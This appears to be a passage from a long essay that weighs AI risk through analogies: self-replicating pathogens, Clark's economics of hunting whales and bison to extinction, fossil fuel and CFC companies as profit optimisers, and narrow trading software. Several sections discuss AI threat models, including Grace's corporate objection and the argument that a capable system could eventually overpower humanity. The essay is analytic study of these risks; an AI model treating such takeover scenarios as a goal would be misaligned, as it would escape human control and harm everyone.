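Something that copies itself can start very small and still have very large effects. A cell that divides once a day, with enough food and no deaths, has more than a billion descendants after 30 days, and nobody has to build them. In practice, food runs out or the cells reach a barrier. The oceans were such a barrier for Bd until people carried it across.

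### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for abilities like these. A bird can fly without a theory of aerodynamics, and a virus can take over a cell without understanding genetics. Blair Fix quotes the phrase in a 2023 essay on his blog, Economics from the Top Down, to argue that fears of AI are nonsense. He writes that evolution selects for the ability to survive and reproduce, and that intelligence matters only where it helps with that. A chatbot can't feed or repair itself, and it stops within seconds if people cut the power. Fix puts the existential risk from AI at "precisely zero" until a machine can sustain and copy itself.

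The first half of Fix's argument supports worries about narrow AI. If an organism can be competent without comprehension, it can also be destructive without it, and a machine wouldn't need to understand the world to do great harm. His case for safety therefore depends on the second half, about self-replication.

Fix is right that no machine maintains itself as a bacterium does. But Bd doesn't maintain itself alone either, since it lives on frogs. He mentions that an innocent-looking file may be a computer virus, which copies itself on machines that other people power and repair and needs no metabolism of its own. People can switch those machines off, but only once they notice the problem, and it took them more than a decade to notice what was happening to the frogs.

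His argument works better against human extinction than against lesser harm. A program that relied on people to run its power stations would be limited much as a one-host disease is. As people died, the power would fail, perhaps in time to save the rest. That limit wouldn't protect a species the program didn't depend on, just as Bd can wipe out a rare frog species and survive in common ones.

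## Hunting for profit: when extinction pays

In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that, under some conditions, an owner who knows everything about a species and wants only profit does best by killing every last animal. Economists had once expected an owner to protect the stock. Unlike the chytrid fungus, which can't tell how many frogs are left, someone who owned a stock of whales could find out how many remained, and would lose an income if they died out. *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* (Munro and Sumaila, 2015) describes a 1962 study of the Pacific halibut fishery that concluded that a private owner would never let a stock fall below the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, however little the owner cared about the future.

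### The growth curve and the discount rate

Suppose that a stretch of ocean can support 150,000 whales. When it is full, deaths cancel out births and the population doesn't grow. When there are fewer whales, each finds more food, and births exceed deaths. The usual formula for this is

F(x) = rx(1 − x/K)

where *x* is the number of whales, *F*(*x*) is the number added in a year, *K* is the number the ocean can support, and *r* is the maximum growth rate, which the population approaches when it is very small. With *r* at 5.33 percent, the curve looks like this:

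| Whales in the sea | Whales added each year | Growth rate | Yearly growth due to one extra whale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 0 | 0% | −5.3% |
| 75,000 | 2,000 | 2.7% | 0% |
| 15,000 | 720 | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| 1,500 | 79 | 5.3% | 5.2% |

The owner can catch as many whales as the stock gains each year without shrinking it. The largest sustainable catch is 2,000 whales a year, from a stock of 75,000.

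The owner also has a *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which future money loses value compared with money today. At a discount rate of 5 percent, £105 next year is worth £100 now, because the owner could invest £100 and have £105 in a year.

Suppose each whale brings a profit of £10,000, however many the owner sells. Keeping 75,000 whales and catching 2,000 a year earns £20 million a year. Killing all 75,000 brings in £750 million, which earns £37.5 million a year if invested at 5 percent. Keeping the whales returns only 2.7 percent a year, so the owner makes more by killing them all.

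The owner could also kill some of the whales and keep the rest. To find the best number to keep, compare what one more whale is worth dead and alive:

1. Killing it brings a profit *p* now. Invested at the discount rate *δ*, this earns *δp* a year.
2. Leaving it alive lets the owner catch *F*′(*x*) more whales every year, worth *F*′(*x*)*p*. Here *F*′(*x*) is the extra growth in the last column of the table.
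3. The owner goes on killing as long as *δ* is greater than *F*′(*x*), and stops when the two are equal.
4. As the whales become fewer, *F*′(*x*) rises, but it never exceeds *r*. If *δ* is greater than *r*, the owner never reaches a stopping point.

This is Clark's result in its simplest form. If killing the last animals is still profitable, extinction is the best plan whenever the discount rate exceeds the maximum growth rate, *r*. The profit per whale cancels out of the comparison, so a higher price wouldn't save the whales. In the example, *r* is slightly above 5 percent, so an owner with a discount rate of 5 percent would stop at about 4,700 whales, while an owner with a rate of 6 percent would kill them all.

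Cherfas concludes in *The price of whales* that self-interest won't make whaling nations restrain themselves. A whaler who leaves whales to breed makes less money than one who kills them and invests the proceeds elsewhere, perhaps in clearing tropical forest.

The whale numbers above are only illustrative, and real species may grow faster. Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources* builds a simulation around Clark's blue whale case, with a maximum growth rate of about 10 percent. It also quotes a stricter condition from Clark, that the discount rate must exceed twice the maximum growth rate. This condition allows for whales that become more expensive to catch as they become scarce, though never so expensive that hunting makes a loss. A living whale is then worth more to the owner, because a larger stock makes every later catch cheaper. In the model,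 this benefit adds at most another *r* to the whale's yearly return. With 10 percent growth, extinction would therefore be certain to pay only at a discount rate above 20 percent, which is high even for a risky business.

A low yield alone doesn't make extinction profitable either. In *Economics And The Resumption Of Commercial Whaling*, Conrad and Bjorndal (1991) estimated that a profitable industry with efficient ships would do best to maintain a stock of 51,000 to 59,000 minke whales and catch 1,600 to 1,750 a year, a yield of about 3 percent.

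### Rising costs and small populations

Scarcity can protect a species by making it too expensive to hunt. Suppose a whaling ship costs £50,000 a day, a whale sells for £10,000, and a ship catches one whale a day for every 1,000 in the sea. With 20,000 whales left, the ship catches 20 a day and makes a large profit. With 5,000 left, it catches five and breaks even. Nobody hunting for profit would reduce the population below 5,000, whatever the discount rate.

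Sinn's *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (1982) generalised this point. If the cost of catching one more animal rises without limit as the stock approaches zero, hunting always becomes unprofitable before the last animal is caught. Extinction is then never the most profitable plan, however slowly the species breeds. Sinn was criticising an earlier model in which a small enough crew could always hunt at a profit, even when hardly any animals were left.

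He admitted that his assumption suits animals scattered across the ocean better than those that gather in herds or shoals. Once a boat has found a shoal of anchovy, the crew can fill its nets even if there are few others. Smith (1975), in *The Primitive Hunter Culture, Pleistocene Extinction, and the Rise of Agriculture*, similarly noted that mammoths and other large herding animals took little effort to hunt for the amount of meat they gave. They also grew slowly, which made them more vulnerable.

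Rising costs may also fail to protect a rare species if hunters are looking for a common one. Whalers who can make a living from fin whales can shoot any blue whale they meet at almost no extra cost. Common frogs similarly sustain the chytrid fungus while it kills rare ones. Sinn's model also holds the price fixed, but if buyers pay more for an animal because it is rare, the price may rise as fast as the cost of finding it.

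Economists still disagree about how often real hunting costs would save a species. Munro, a long-standing co-author of Clark's, and Sumaila describe a dispute that began in 2007, when Quentin Grafton and colleagues claimed that the most profitable stocks are large in practice and that there is no threat of extinction. Much depends on two numbers in the catch formula, which measure how strongly the catch responds to extra effort and to extra fish. Clark's side showed that extinction never pays in Grafton's model if the two numbers add up to more than 1. If they add up to 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes it pay. For one of the disputed fisheries, the Grafton team's own estimates added up to exactly 1.

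High costs also don't save a species if hunters give up only once it is too small to sustain itself. Many animals have a minimum viable population, below which deaths exceed births because, for example, the survivors can't find mates. Suppose that the whales in the shipping example need a population of 6,000 to sustain themselves. Hunting pays until only 5,000 are left, so the whales will die out even if the last 5,000 are never worth chasing. Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, found that for animals that anyone may hunt, extinction depends entirely on whether the minimum viable population is larger than the population at which hunting stops paying.

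An owner can also profit most by killing off a stock. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper (1988) proved that this is true at any discount rate if the stock starts close enough to its minimum viable size and hunting is still profitable below that size. A population just above the minimum grows extremely slowly. Suppose the minimum is 1,000 animals and 1,010 are left. If the surplus of 10 grows by 5 percent a year, the surplus takes more than 90 years to reach 1,000. Even at a discount rate of only 2 percent, £1 in 90 years is worth about 17 pence today, so an owner may well prefer to sell all 1,010 now.

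Whether extinction pays can also depend on how many animals the owner starts with. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser assume that each extra animal brings less benefit as the owner sells more at once. A discount rate above the species' growth rate then makes extinction optimal only if few animals are left at the start. An owner who begins with a large stock may keep it indefinitely, but extinction can become optimal if somebody else depletes the stock first.

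### Hunting without an owner

Nobody owned the whales of the Antarctic or the bison of the Great Plains, so Clark's patient calculation doesn't describe what the hunters did. Economists use the term *open access* for a stock that anyone may hunt. If one crew spares a whale so that it can breed, another will probably kill it. The first crew gives up all the profit from that whale and gets almost none of the benefit of sparing it, so each crew acts as if the future were worth nothing, even if its members care about it a great deal.

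Under open access, more ships join as long as hunting pays. In the shipping example, they keep coming until 5,000 whales are left and nobody makes a profit. A sole owner would normally stop earlier, because sparing whales makes later catches cheaper, but an owner with a high enough discount rate may leave no more whales than open access does.

Hunting can reduce stocks further when the ships have no other use. Say that £20,000 of the £50,000 daily cost goes towards buying the ship. A company counts this cost when deciding whether to build a ship, but once it has one it can't sell, it keeps hunting as long as the catch covers the other £30,000, which means until 3,000 whales are left. Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, showed that even a sole owner may hunt a stock down further once the fleet is paid for. Munro and Sumaila cite later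 work in which Robert McKelvey found the same problem under open access, where the stock could fall well below the usual break-even point.

An open-access hunter only has to check whether today's catch covers today's costs. This requires no plan and no knowledge of the species' growth rate.

### The bison

The American bison is the clearest case of a new market destroying a wild population. *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions* (Taylor and Weder, 2023) reports that bison numbers first fell because people took over their habitat, then collapsed when a new tanning method created a market for raw hides.

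Taylor described the bison's decline in detail in a 2011 study. Clearing bison from the land east of the Mississippi took more than a century. Some 10 to 15 million were still alive on the Great Plains around 1870, but hunters killed nearly all of them in little more than ten years. In about 1871, tanners in England and Germany had learned to turn the hides into tough leather for shoe soles and factory machine belts. Taylor estimated from trade statistics that the United States exported about six million hides between 1871 and 1883. By the late 19th century, fewer than 100 bison were left.

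Foreign demand mattered because of its size. If hunters had sold only to Americans, millions of extra hides would have pushed the price down and slowed the slaughter. But European factories could use bison leather in place of cattle leather, and the cattle trade was so large that the added bison hides hardly affected the price. Anyone with a rifle could join in, and because bison live in herds, the last large groups were still fairly cheap to hunt.

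Other historians put more weight on the railways, or on an army that wanted to deprive the Plains nations of their food. These causes are compatible with Taylor's, since hunters needed the railways to ship hides. The exports are strong evidence for his account because the slaughter sped up when the new market opened.

Open access probably harmed the bison more than Clark's condition would have. Bison breed much faster than whales, and protected herds can grow by more than 10 percent a year. An owner might have kept a large herd and sold some hides every year, unless cattle on the same grass paid better. In 1874 Congress passed a bill to restrict the hunt, but President Grant let it lapse unsigned.

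### Antarctic whaling

Whalers killed almost three million whales in the 20th century and reduced some populations by as much as 99 percent. In the Antarctic, they began with humpbacks and blue whales, then moved to fin whales and later to smaller species. Taylor and Weder describe a similar pattern among sharks. As one species runs out, buyers turn to those that remain, so the total catch can look steady while one population after another collapses. In their model, the slowest-growing species disappears first.

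The whaling nations tried to limit the catch. They signed a convention in 1946 and set a yearly quota for the Antarctic in "blue whale units". One blue whale counted as much as two fin whales or six sei whales, roughly in line with the oil each gave. The unit was a proxy for the industry's output and did not reflect which species were in trouble. A fleet could fill the quota with any mixture of species, and its crews had every reason to shoot a blue whale whenever they saw one. Governments also used doubts about whale numbers to justify putting off cuts.

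The hunt took far more than any whale population could replace. *Plight of the Whales*, written during the hunt, estimated that crews caught about a third of the whales in each Antarctic season. Even a population growing at 10 percent a year would shrink quickly at that rate. The same article judged that properly managed stocks could have supplied tens of thousands of whales every year. By then, blue whales were so few that they would need fifty years of complete protection before they could yield a worthwhile catch. Sports Illustrated's *When a Race Breathes No More* (1970) reported that the Antarctic catch of fin whales had fallen from more than 30,000 a year in the early 1960s to some 2,500. It also warned that occasional "accidental" harpooning might help finish off the blue whale.

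The International Whaling Commission, set up by the 1946 convention, protected blue whales in the 1960s, although Soviet fleets secretly went on killing them. In 1982 its members voted for a moratorium on all commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986. By then, hunting the largest species had mostly become unprofitable because so few were left. The moratorium came too late to prevent the collapse, but it probably stopped heavy hunting from resuming as numbers recovered. Norway, Japan and Iceland have since hunted some whales commercially.

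Humpbacks have recovered strongly, and several populations are close to their pre-whaling numbers. Antarctic blue whales fell from more than 200,000 to a few hundred. They have increased since, but only to a small fraction of their original number.

A profit-seeking owner might have ordered a moratorium too. In the model of Clark and his two co-authors, an owner who takes over a depleted stock, and can resell the ships, stops all fishing until the stock reaches its most profitable size. This works only if that size is above zero and the animals recover soon enough for the wait to pay off. *Saving the Whales* examined whether a policy based only on profit could have saved the bowhead whales of the eastern Arctic, another population that whalers destroyed, and found that it could have done so only under implausible assumptions.

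### What the profit rule omits

Cyanobacteria and the chytrid fungus destroyed other organisms whose survival had no effect on the destroyers' reproductive success. Clark's owner accounts for everything about the whales that affects profit, including an accurate count, a correct growth rate and a price, and kills them because another asset grows faster. Like the residential streets in the satnav example, the whales have some value in the calculation, but too little to change the decision.

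Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, added a value for living animals to a model like Clark's. Wild populations contain genetic variety that medicine and farming may need. Wheat in the American Northwest, for example, lost its resistance to a fungal disease within about five years, and breeders had to turn to wild varieties for new strains. A larger population contains more variety, so each living animal adds some value. This means the best plan keeps more animals and extinction becomes less likely, though extinction can still be the best plan if the added value is small. A private owner would also tend to ignore much of the value, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

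Clark's owner also knows the prices and growth rates in advance, so has nothing to gain by waiting to learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why waiting has value when a decision is irreversible and better information may arrive. Fisher's 1987 paper restates their argument for a piece of wild land, and the same argument applies to whales.

Suppose an owner can earn £200 million by killing off a whale population now, or £150 million in today's money by killing it off in ten years. There is a one-in-ten chance that, by then, researchers will have found a use for living whales worth £1,000 million. Otherwise, living whales will be worth nothing.

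An owner who relies on averages values living whales at one-tenth of £1,000 million, or £100 million. Killing them later is worth £150 million, and killing them now is worth even more, so the owner kills them now.

This reasoning ignores the fact that the owner can wait for the researchers' results before deciding. If they find the use, the owner keeps the whales, and if they don't, the owner can still kill them for £150 million. Waiting is therefore worth 0.1 × £1,000 million + 0.9 × £150 million, or £235 million, which is more than the £200 million from killing them now. The extra £85 million is the *option value* of keeping both choices open. In general, for two uncertain amounts *A* and *B*,

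E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])

where E means the average over everything that might happen. Choosing after the facts are known is, on average, at least as good as choosing before. If the owner destroys the whales now, that later choice is gone.

Option value doesn't rule out every extinction. If the chance of finding the use were only one in fifty, waiting would be worth £167 million, and killing the whales now would pay better. A shrewd owner who cared only about profit would count any option that could bring in a profit, but would ignore options that would benefit only other people, such as a discovery that anyone could use for free. Under open access, even a profitable option is worth little to a hunter, because someone else will probably kill the animals first.

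### How much intelligence the hunts needed

The whalers and hide hunters optimised for profit, and most of them could count on only the current season's earnings. They could sell the animals as oil, meat or leather, and gained very little from leaving them alive. People had built the steamships, explosive harpoons, rifles and railways that let the hunters reach more animals and sell to buyers on other continents.

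Much of that reach came from general intelligence. People invented a harpoon that could kill the fast-swimming fin whale, and the tanners' discovery opened a new market. Taylor and Weder give another example, the passenger pigeon, a North American bird that hunters wiped out after the telegraph let them share the flocks' locations. None of the inventors needed to want an extinction. A narrow program with the same objective, but only the hunting methods of 1800, would have killed far fewer whales.

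Deciding to destroy a species takes much less intelligence than inventing the means. Clark's condition compares two percentages, and an open-access hunter only has to compare a day's takings with a day's costs. A simple program could make either comparison. If people had already built the fleet and let the program direct it, the program could carry on the slaughter without inventing anything. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily help the whales, since the owner in Clark's model understands the consequences perfectly and wants only the money.

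People eventually stopped most commercial whaling, and the hunters had ordinary human reasons to give way, such as public opinion and pressure from other governments. The bison survived partly because a few ranchers had caught calves and bred them. Several hundred thousand are alive today, most in commercial herds.

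## Companies as single-objective systems: fossil fuels and CFCs

Like the whalers, the companies that sold coal, oil and gas and those that made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) worked for profit. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These gases thin the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. By the 1970s scientists had warned about both CFCs and carbon dioxide. Rich countries had almost stopped making CFCs by 1996, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025. Since both industries sought profit, that motive alone can't explain why only one of them stopped.

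### Are companies already misaligned?

An optimiser is misaligned if its objective differs from what people want. Russell defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, which covers companies and nations as well as thermostats. In the interview that the NZ Herald reprinted, he called shareholder capitalism a system with a bad target, because people had told companies to maximise returns to shareholders and ignore everything else, including the environment.

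Russell is more cautious in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In a footnote, he credits Hillis with the analogy between uncontrollable AI and fossil fuel companies that maximise profit at the expense of humanity's future. He uses the analogy as further evidence that badly specified objectives are dangerous, and does not repeat the claim from the interview that the industry is a sort of superintelligence.

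Stross explained why companies with very different products behave alike. A brewery and an insurer both need revenue, because a company without it goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. Revenue is therefore an instrumental goal, one that is useful for almost any objective. Companies usually earn it by selling what they were set up to sell, but they may also lobby for laws that bring them money. Stross's main example was the car industry together with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it, which he called a paperclip-maximising ecosystem that killed about 1.25 million people a year in road accidents.

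He also conceded that real companies have "multiple agendas", including their official purpose, profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge. He credited regulation with making cars much safer, but warned that industries can capture their regulators and that laws often come too late. Boing Boing interpreted the talk as saying that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting their fear of the businesses they nominally run onto computers. That may be true of some billionaires, but it doesn't affect whether the AI would be dangerous.

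Russell's phrase "fixed objective" is too strong for most companies. The legal scholar Lynn Stout argued in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that American law doesn't oblige directors to maximise shareholder value. Competition still pushes companies towards profit, because a company that gives up a lucrative product usually loses the customers to a rival. Profit is therefore the main influence on what companies do, even where it isn't their only stated goal.

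### What Exxon's scientists projected

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the known projections that the oil company's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average they forecast 0.20°C of warming per decade, close to what happened. The scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, which was roughly right.

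Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, nevertheless told an oil conference in Beijing in 1997 that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public. Shell also had good forecasts, and warned in a confidential 1988 report that by the time warming could be detected, it might be too late for effective countermeasures.

Exxon's forecasts were about as good as those independent scientists were publishing at the time, so secrecy can't be the main reason governments acted slowly. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences had already estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. But companies spent heavily to make the science look less certain than it was, which probably delayed action by years, though nobody can say how many.

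An accurate forecast of the damage didn't change Exxon's business. Other people would bear nearly all of the damage, so it hardly affected Exxon's profits. Similarly, an owner in Clark's model of whaling could know exactly what would happen and keep hunting.

A company that had to pay for the damage might still give it little weight, because much of it would occur far in the future. At a discount rate of 5 percent, £1 million of damage in 200 years counts as about £58 today.

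### How long the warming lasts

Susan Solomon and three colleagues showed in *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions* (2009) that temperatures would not fall much for at least 1,000 years after emissions stopped. The oceans and land slowly absorb carbon dioxide, which weakens the greenhouse effect. But the oceans also absorb less heat as they warm, which leaves more in the air, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Sea levels keep rising for centuries because deep water warms slowly and ice sheets take a long time to melt.

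Later work supports the main result. In *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, Andrew MacDougall and colleagues (2020) compared simulations from 18 climate models in which carbon dioxide emissions stopped suddenly. Fifty years later, the simulated Earth had cooled by an average of 0.07°C. Results ranged from 0.36°C of cooling to 0.29°C of further warming, so the Earth could still warm somewhat after emissions end.

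The warming is therefore irreversible, but if emissions ended, temperatures would probably level off within a few years or decades.

People could in principle cool the planet by removing carbon dioxide from the air. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, estimates that 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide cause about 0.45°C of warming. If removing carbon dioxide cools the planet as much as adding it warms it, cooling by 0.1°C means removing about 220 billion tonnes. Removal by machine now costs several hundred dollars a tonne or more. Even at $100 a tonne, this would cost $22 trillion, about a fifth of the world's yearly economic output. Costs may fall, but for now the warming meets the definition of irreversible over a century or more.

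It has also contributed to at least one extinction. The Bramble Cay melomys, a small rodent, lived on a single low island near the Great Barrier Reef. Researchers blamed its disappearance on repeated seawater flooding, made worse by rising sea levels, and the Australian government declared the species extinct in 2019.

### How governments ended CFC production

In 1928 Thomas Midgley and other chemists working for General Motors developed CFCs as a safer refrigerant. Refrigerators of the time used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable, and they hardly reacted with anything.

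That stability turned out to be the problem. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen to the gases:

1. CFCs don't break down in the lower atmosphere or wash out in rain, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer is.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there splits off a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
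4. The product meets a loose oxygen atom and releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and starts again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The industry disputed the theory. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harming health by depleting the ozone layer, then spent years opposing regulation. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

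In 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had recorded low values too, but the software that processed its data had flagged them as possible errors. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Research flights over Antarctica that month found that ozone was scarce where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, was plentiful, which was strong evidence that chlorine was causing the loss. In March 1988, after a scientific panel reported losses over the northern hemisphere as well, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

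Later amendments turned the halving into a full phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and rich countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch.

Ozone is recovering slowly because some CFCs last about a century in the air. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme estimated that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The WMO repeated those dates in September 2025.

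In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world where CFC use kept growing by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

The treaty did not change the producers' motive. After 2012, emissions of one CFC rose although countries reported almost no production. Researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, where some foam makers had gone back to it because it was cheap. Emissions fell again after scientists published the evidence and the authorities cracked down. Producers also replaced CFCs with legal chemicals, many of which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty had penalised damage to the ozone layer but not warming, until governments agreed in 2016 to cut those gases too.

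### Why only one industry stopped

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a couple of dozen companies made nearly all the rest, so negotiators had only a few producers to deal with. Fossil fuel production is also fairly concentrated. According to the Carbon Majors database, 57 producers, many of them state-owned, accounted for 80 percent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement between 2016 and 2022. The two industries differ much more in how heavily everybody else depends on their products. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and billions of people burn them directly.

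CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and its chemists could develop substitutes. The substitutes were more expensive, so they would sell poorly while CFCs were legal. This gave DuPont a reason to support a worldwide ban, which would remove the cheaper competition. An oil company that stopped selling oil would lose most of its business, and would often have no special advantage in making the replacement.

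Solar panels and wind turbines are now cheap, but companies don't retire old equipment as soon as a cheap substitute appears. The owner of a coal plant keeps running it as long as the electricity sells for more than the cost of fuel and labour, just as a whaling company keeps using ships it can't sell.

Cutting CFCs and cutting fossil fuels also had very different expected costs and benefits. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates for the United States alone. The government expected the Montreal Protocol to bring Americans about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion. Cutting CFCs would have been worth the cost even if no other country had joined in. For the 1997 climate treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, he cited an economic model that estimated $12 billion in benefits to America and $325 billion in costs.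 Many economists think such models greatly understated the damage from warming, but the estimates help to explain the politics. Each country pays for its own cuts while the whole world benefits, much as a whaling crew that spared a whale mostly helped other crews.

Evidence of harm also came sooner for CFCs than for fossil fuels. Scientists found a hole in the ozone layer 11 years after the first warning about CFCs, in a place and season where ozone had previously been stable. Global temperature varies naturally from year to year, so the warming trend took longer to detect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change first reported a discernible human influence on the climate in 1995, almost a century after the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that carbon dioxide could warm the planet.

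Two cases can't settle which of these differences mattered most, but they cast doubt on Russell's remark that the fossil fuel industry won because it outwitted everybody else. DuPont also employed clever people and had plenty of money for lobbying, but it lost. The oil industry's advantage probably came less from superior intelligence than from selling something the world found very hard to give up.

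In both industries, people used general intelligence to serve the companies' objective when they invented the refrigerants and found the oil. People also used it to discover the harm and, in the case of CFCs, to find a solution.

### Grace's objection

If a company is already a misaligned optimiser, the usual argument for AI catastrophe ought to apply to it. In Grace's version for corporations, it runs roughly like this:

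1. Any given corporation is likely to pursue goals, because doing so pays.
2. Its goals will probably be disastrous if fully achieved. Good goals are hard to specify, and a bad one such as maximising revenue can be useful for a while.
3. Corporations can do far more than any individual, so they will take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually gathering power and resources.

Companies haven't done this, so the argument must have a false premise or lack one that separates AI from companies.

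The comparison between companies and single-objective systems is imperfect because companies consist of people, who can refuse orders or tell outsiders what is going on. But Exxon's scientists forecast the warming correctly, and the company kept selling fossil fuels. Stross points out that a company can replace its staff, even a chief executive who damages it.

Another reply is that companies are not much smarter than people. A company of 100,000 can do more work than one person, but it may not be able to solve a harder problem. In an example Grace gives elsewhere in her essay, the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but not 10, so society as a whole can't solve a 10 either. An AI that could solve one would have an ability that no company could get by hiring people.

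Companies are also less coherent than an ideal optimiser. Departments compete for budgets, and a new chief executive may drop the old one's plans. But Grace thinks AI systems may be incoherent too. She imagines one that behaves like a person trying to make Walmart profitable. It would forecast sales and plan strategy, but it wouldn't develop technology to control everybody's brains, because its makers didn't design that kind of behaviour.

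Each of these replies adds a condition that Grace thinks the argument about AI must then state. Anyone who thinks companies are safe because they are not smart enough is claiming that AI will be much smarter, and needs to give evidence for that.

Some researchers who answered her essay argued that the missing condition is a clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity, which companies lack. Any one company employs only a small part of the human race. Walmart, with about 2.1 million employees, has roughly one person in every 3,900. An extremely well-coordinated company might still become dangerous, but in practice its staff only partly share one another's values, and poor coordination makes it much less effective. On this view, AI developers, by contrast, will keep building more capable systems, because people want difficult things done and competitors keep raising the standard, and eventually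 a system will be able to overpower everyone. The researchers accept that economic competition could also end very badly, but expect this to happen much more slowly.

This is a good answer to Grace, though it makes the case for catastrophe depend on a forecast of how far AI abilities will grow. It also weakens the case that narrow AI is dangerous. If companies can't overpower humanity because their abilities are limited, a program with much more limited abilities should be even less able to. It could do the kind of damage companies have done only if it had a similar reach.

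### Governments as a stronger comparison

The governments of the United States and China command far more money and force than any company, and governments keep companies in check. No oil company has nuclear weapons, partly because no government would allow it. The good record of companies may therefore be partly due to these stronger organisations, and a sufficiently powerful AI might have nothing stronger to keep it in check.

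Governments have a much worse record. In China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials were under pressure to meet grain targets, so they optimised reported grain, a proxy for food, by reporting harvests that didn't exist. The state took its share on the basis of those reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

Governments have also built arsenals that could kill a large part of humanity, and have come close to using them by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. His decision supports the reply that organisations are safer because they consist of people, but it also suggests that their safety may depend heavily on one person.

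No government has ruled the whole world or lasted forever. Governments also pursue many aims at once, so their disasters are weak evidence about single-objective systems. But those disasters do undermine the inference from Grace's objection, that humanity has lived safely with very powerful organisations and can expect to go on doing so.

### Is a company a narrow optimiser?

A company has a fairly narrow objective and very broad abilities. In the 1970s Exxon funded a maker of solar cells, and Stanley Whittingham, a chemist at Exxon, developed an early rechargeable lithium battery. A narrow optimiser in the oil business couldn't have invented that battery. Exxon's staff had the abilities to do so, but the company later dropped the work because it did not look profitable enough.

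| | Fossil fuels | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| **What was optimised?** | Mainly profit | Mainly profit |
| **What was left out?** | Damage from warming, most of it to other people and later generations | Damage to the ozone layer |
| **What gave it reach?** | Worldwide demand for energy, and an atmosphere that mixes the gas everywhere | Worldwide sales, and gases stable enough to reach the stratosphere |
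| **How much general intelligence took part?** | A great deal, including accurate forecasts of the harm | A great deal, including the discovery of the harm and the substitutes |
| **Could anyone stop or undo it?** | People can stop further warming, but can't feasibly reverse what has happened within a century | Governments stopped nearly all production, and ozone should recover by about 2066 |

Human staff found the oil, built the markets and lobbied the governments. Companies are therefore like the sales director who works only for this quarter's figure, not like the chess program. Oil companies, like whaling companies, are only weak evidence about what a program with few abilities could do.

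A simple program could run an existing oil field or whaling fleet for profit, and the carbon dioxide from the oil would warm the planet as much as if people ran the field. But the program couldn't have persuaded a government to delay a carbon tax, and if the government imposed one, the program would just cut production whenever the tax made a barrel unprofitable.

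## Narrow software: trading programs and molecule-design models

Programs with no more understanding than that imaginary oil-field controller already do much of the buying and selling on stock exchanges. They act without waiting for a person and have lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour, but an exchange can cancel trades. Other narrow programs only propose designs for new drugs and proteins, but someone who made the wrong design might do irreversible harm.

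### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4 percent, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and their staffs published their conclusions that September in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a post on the blog Can Turtles Fly, reprints the summary.

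Investors were nervous that day about Greek government debt, and buyers were getting scarce. At 2:32 p.m. the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, so selling them would protect the company if the shares it held lost value.

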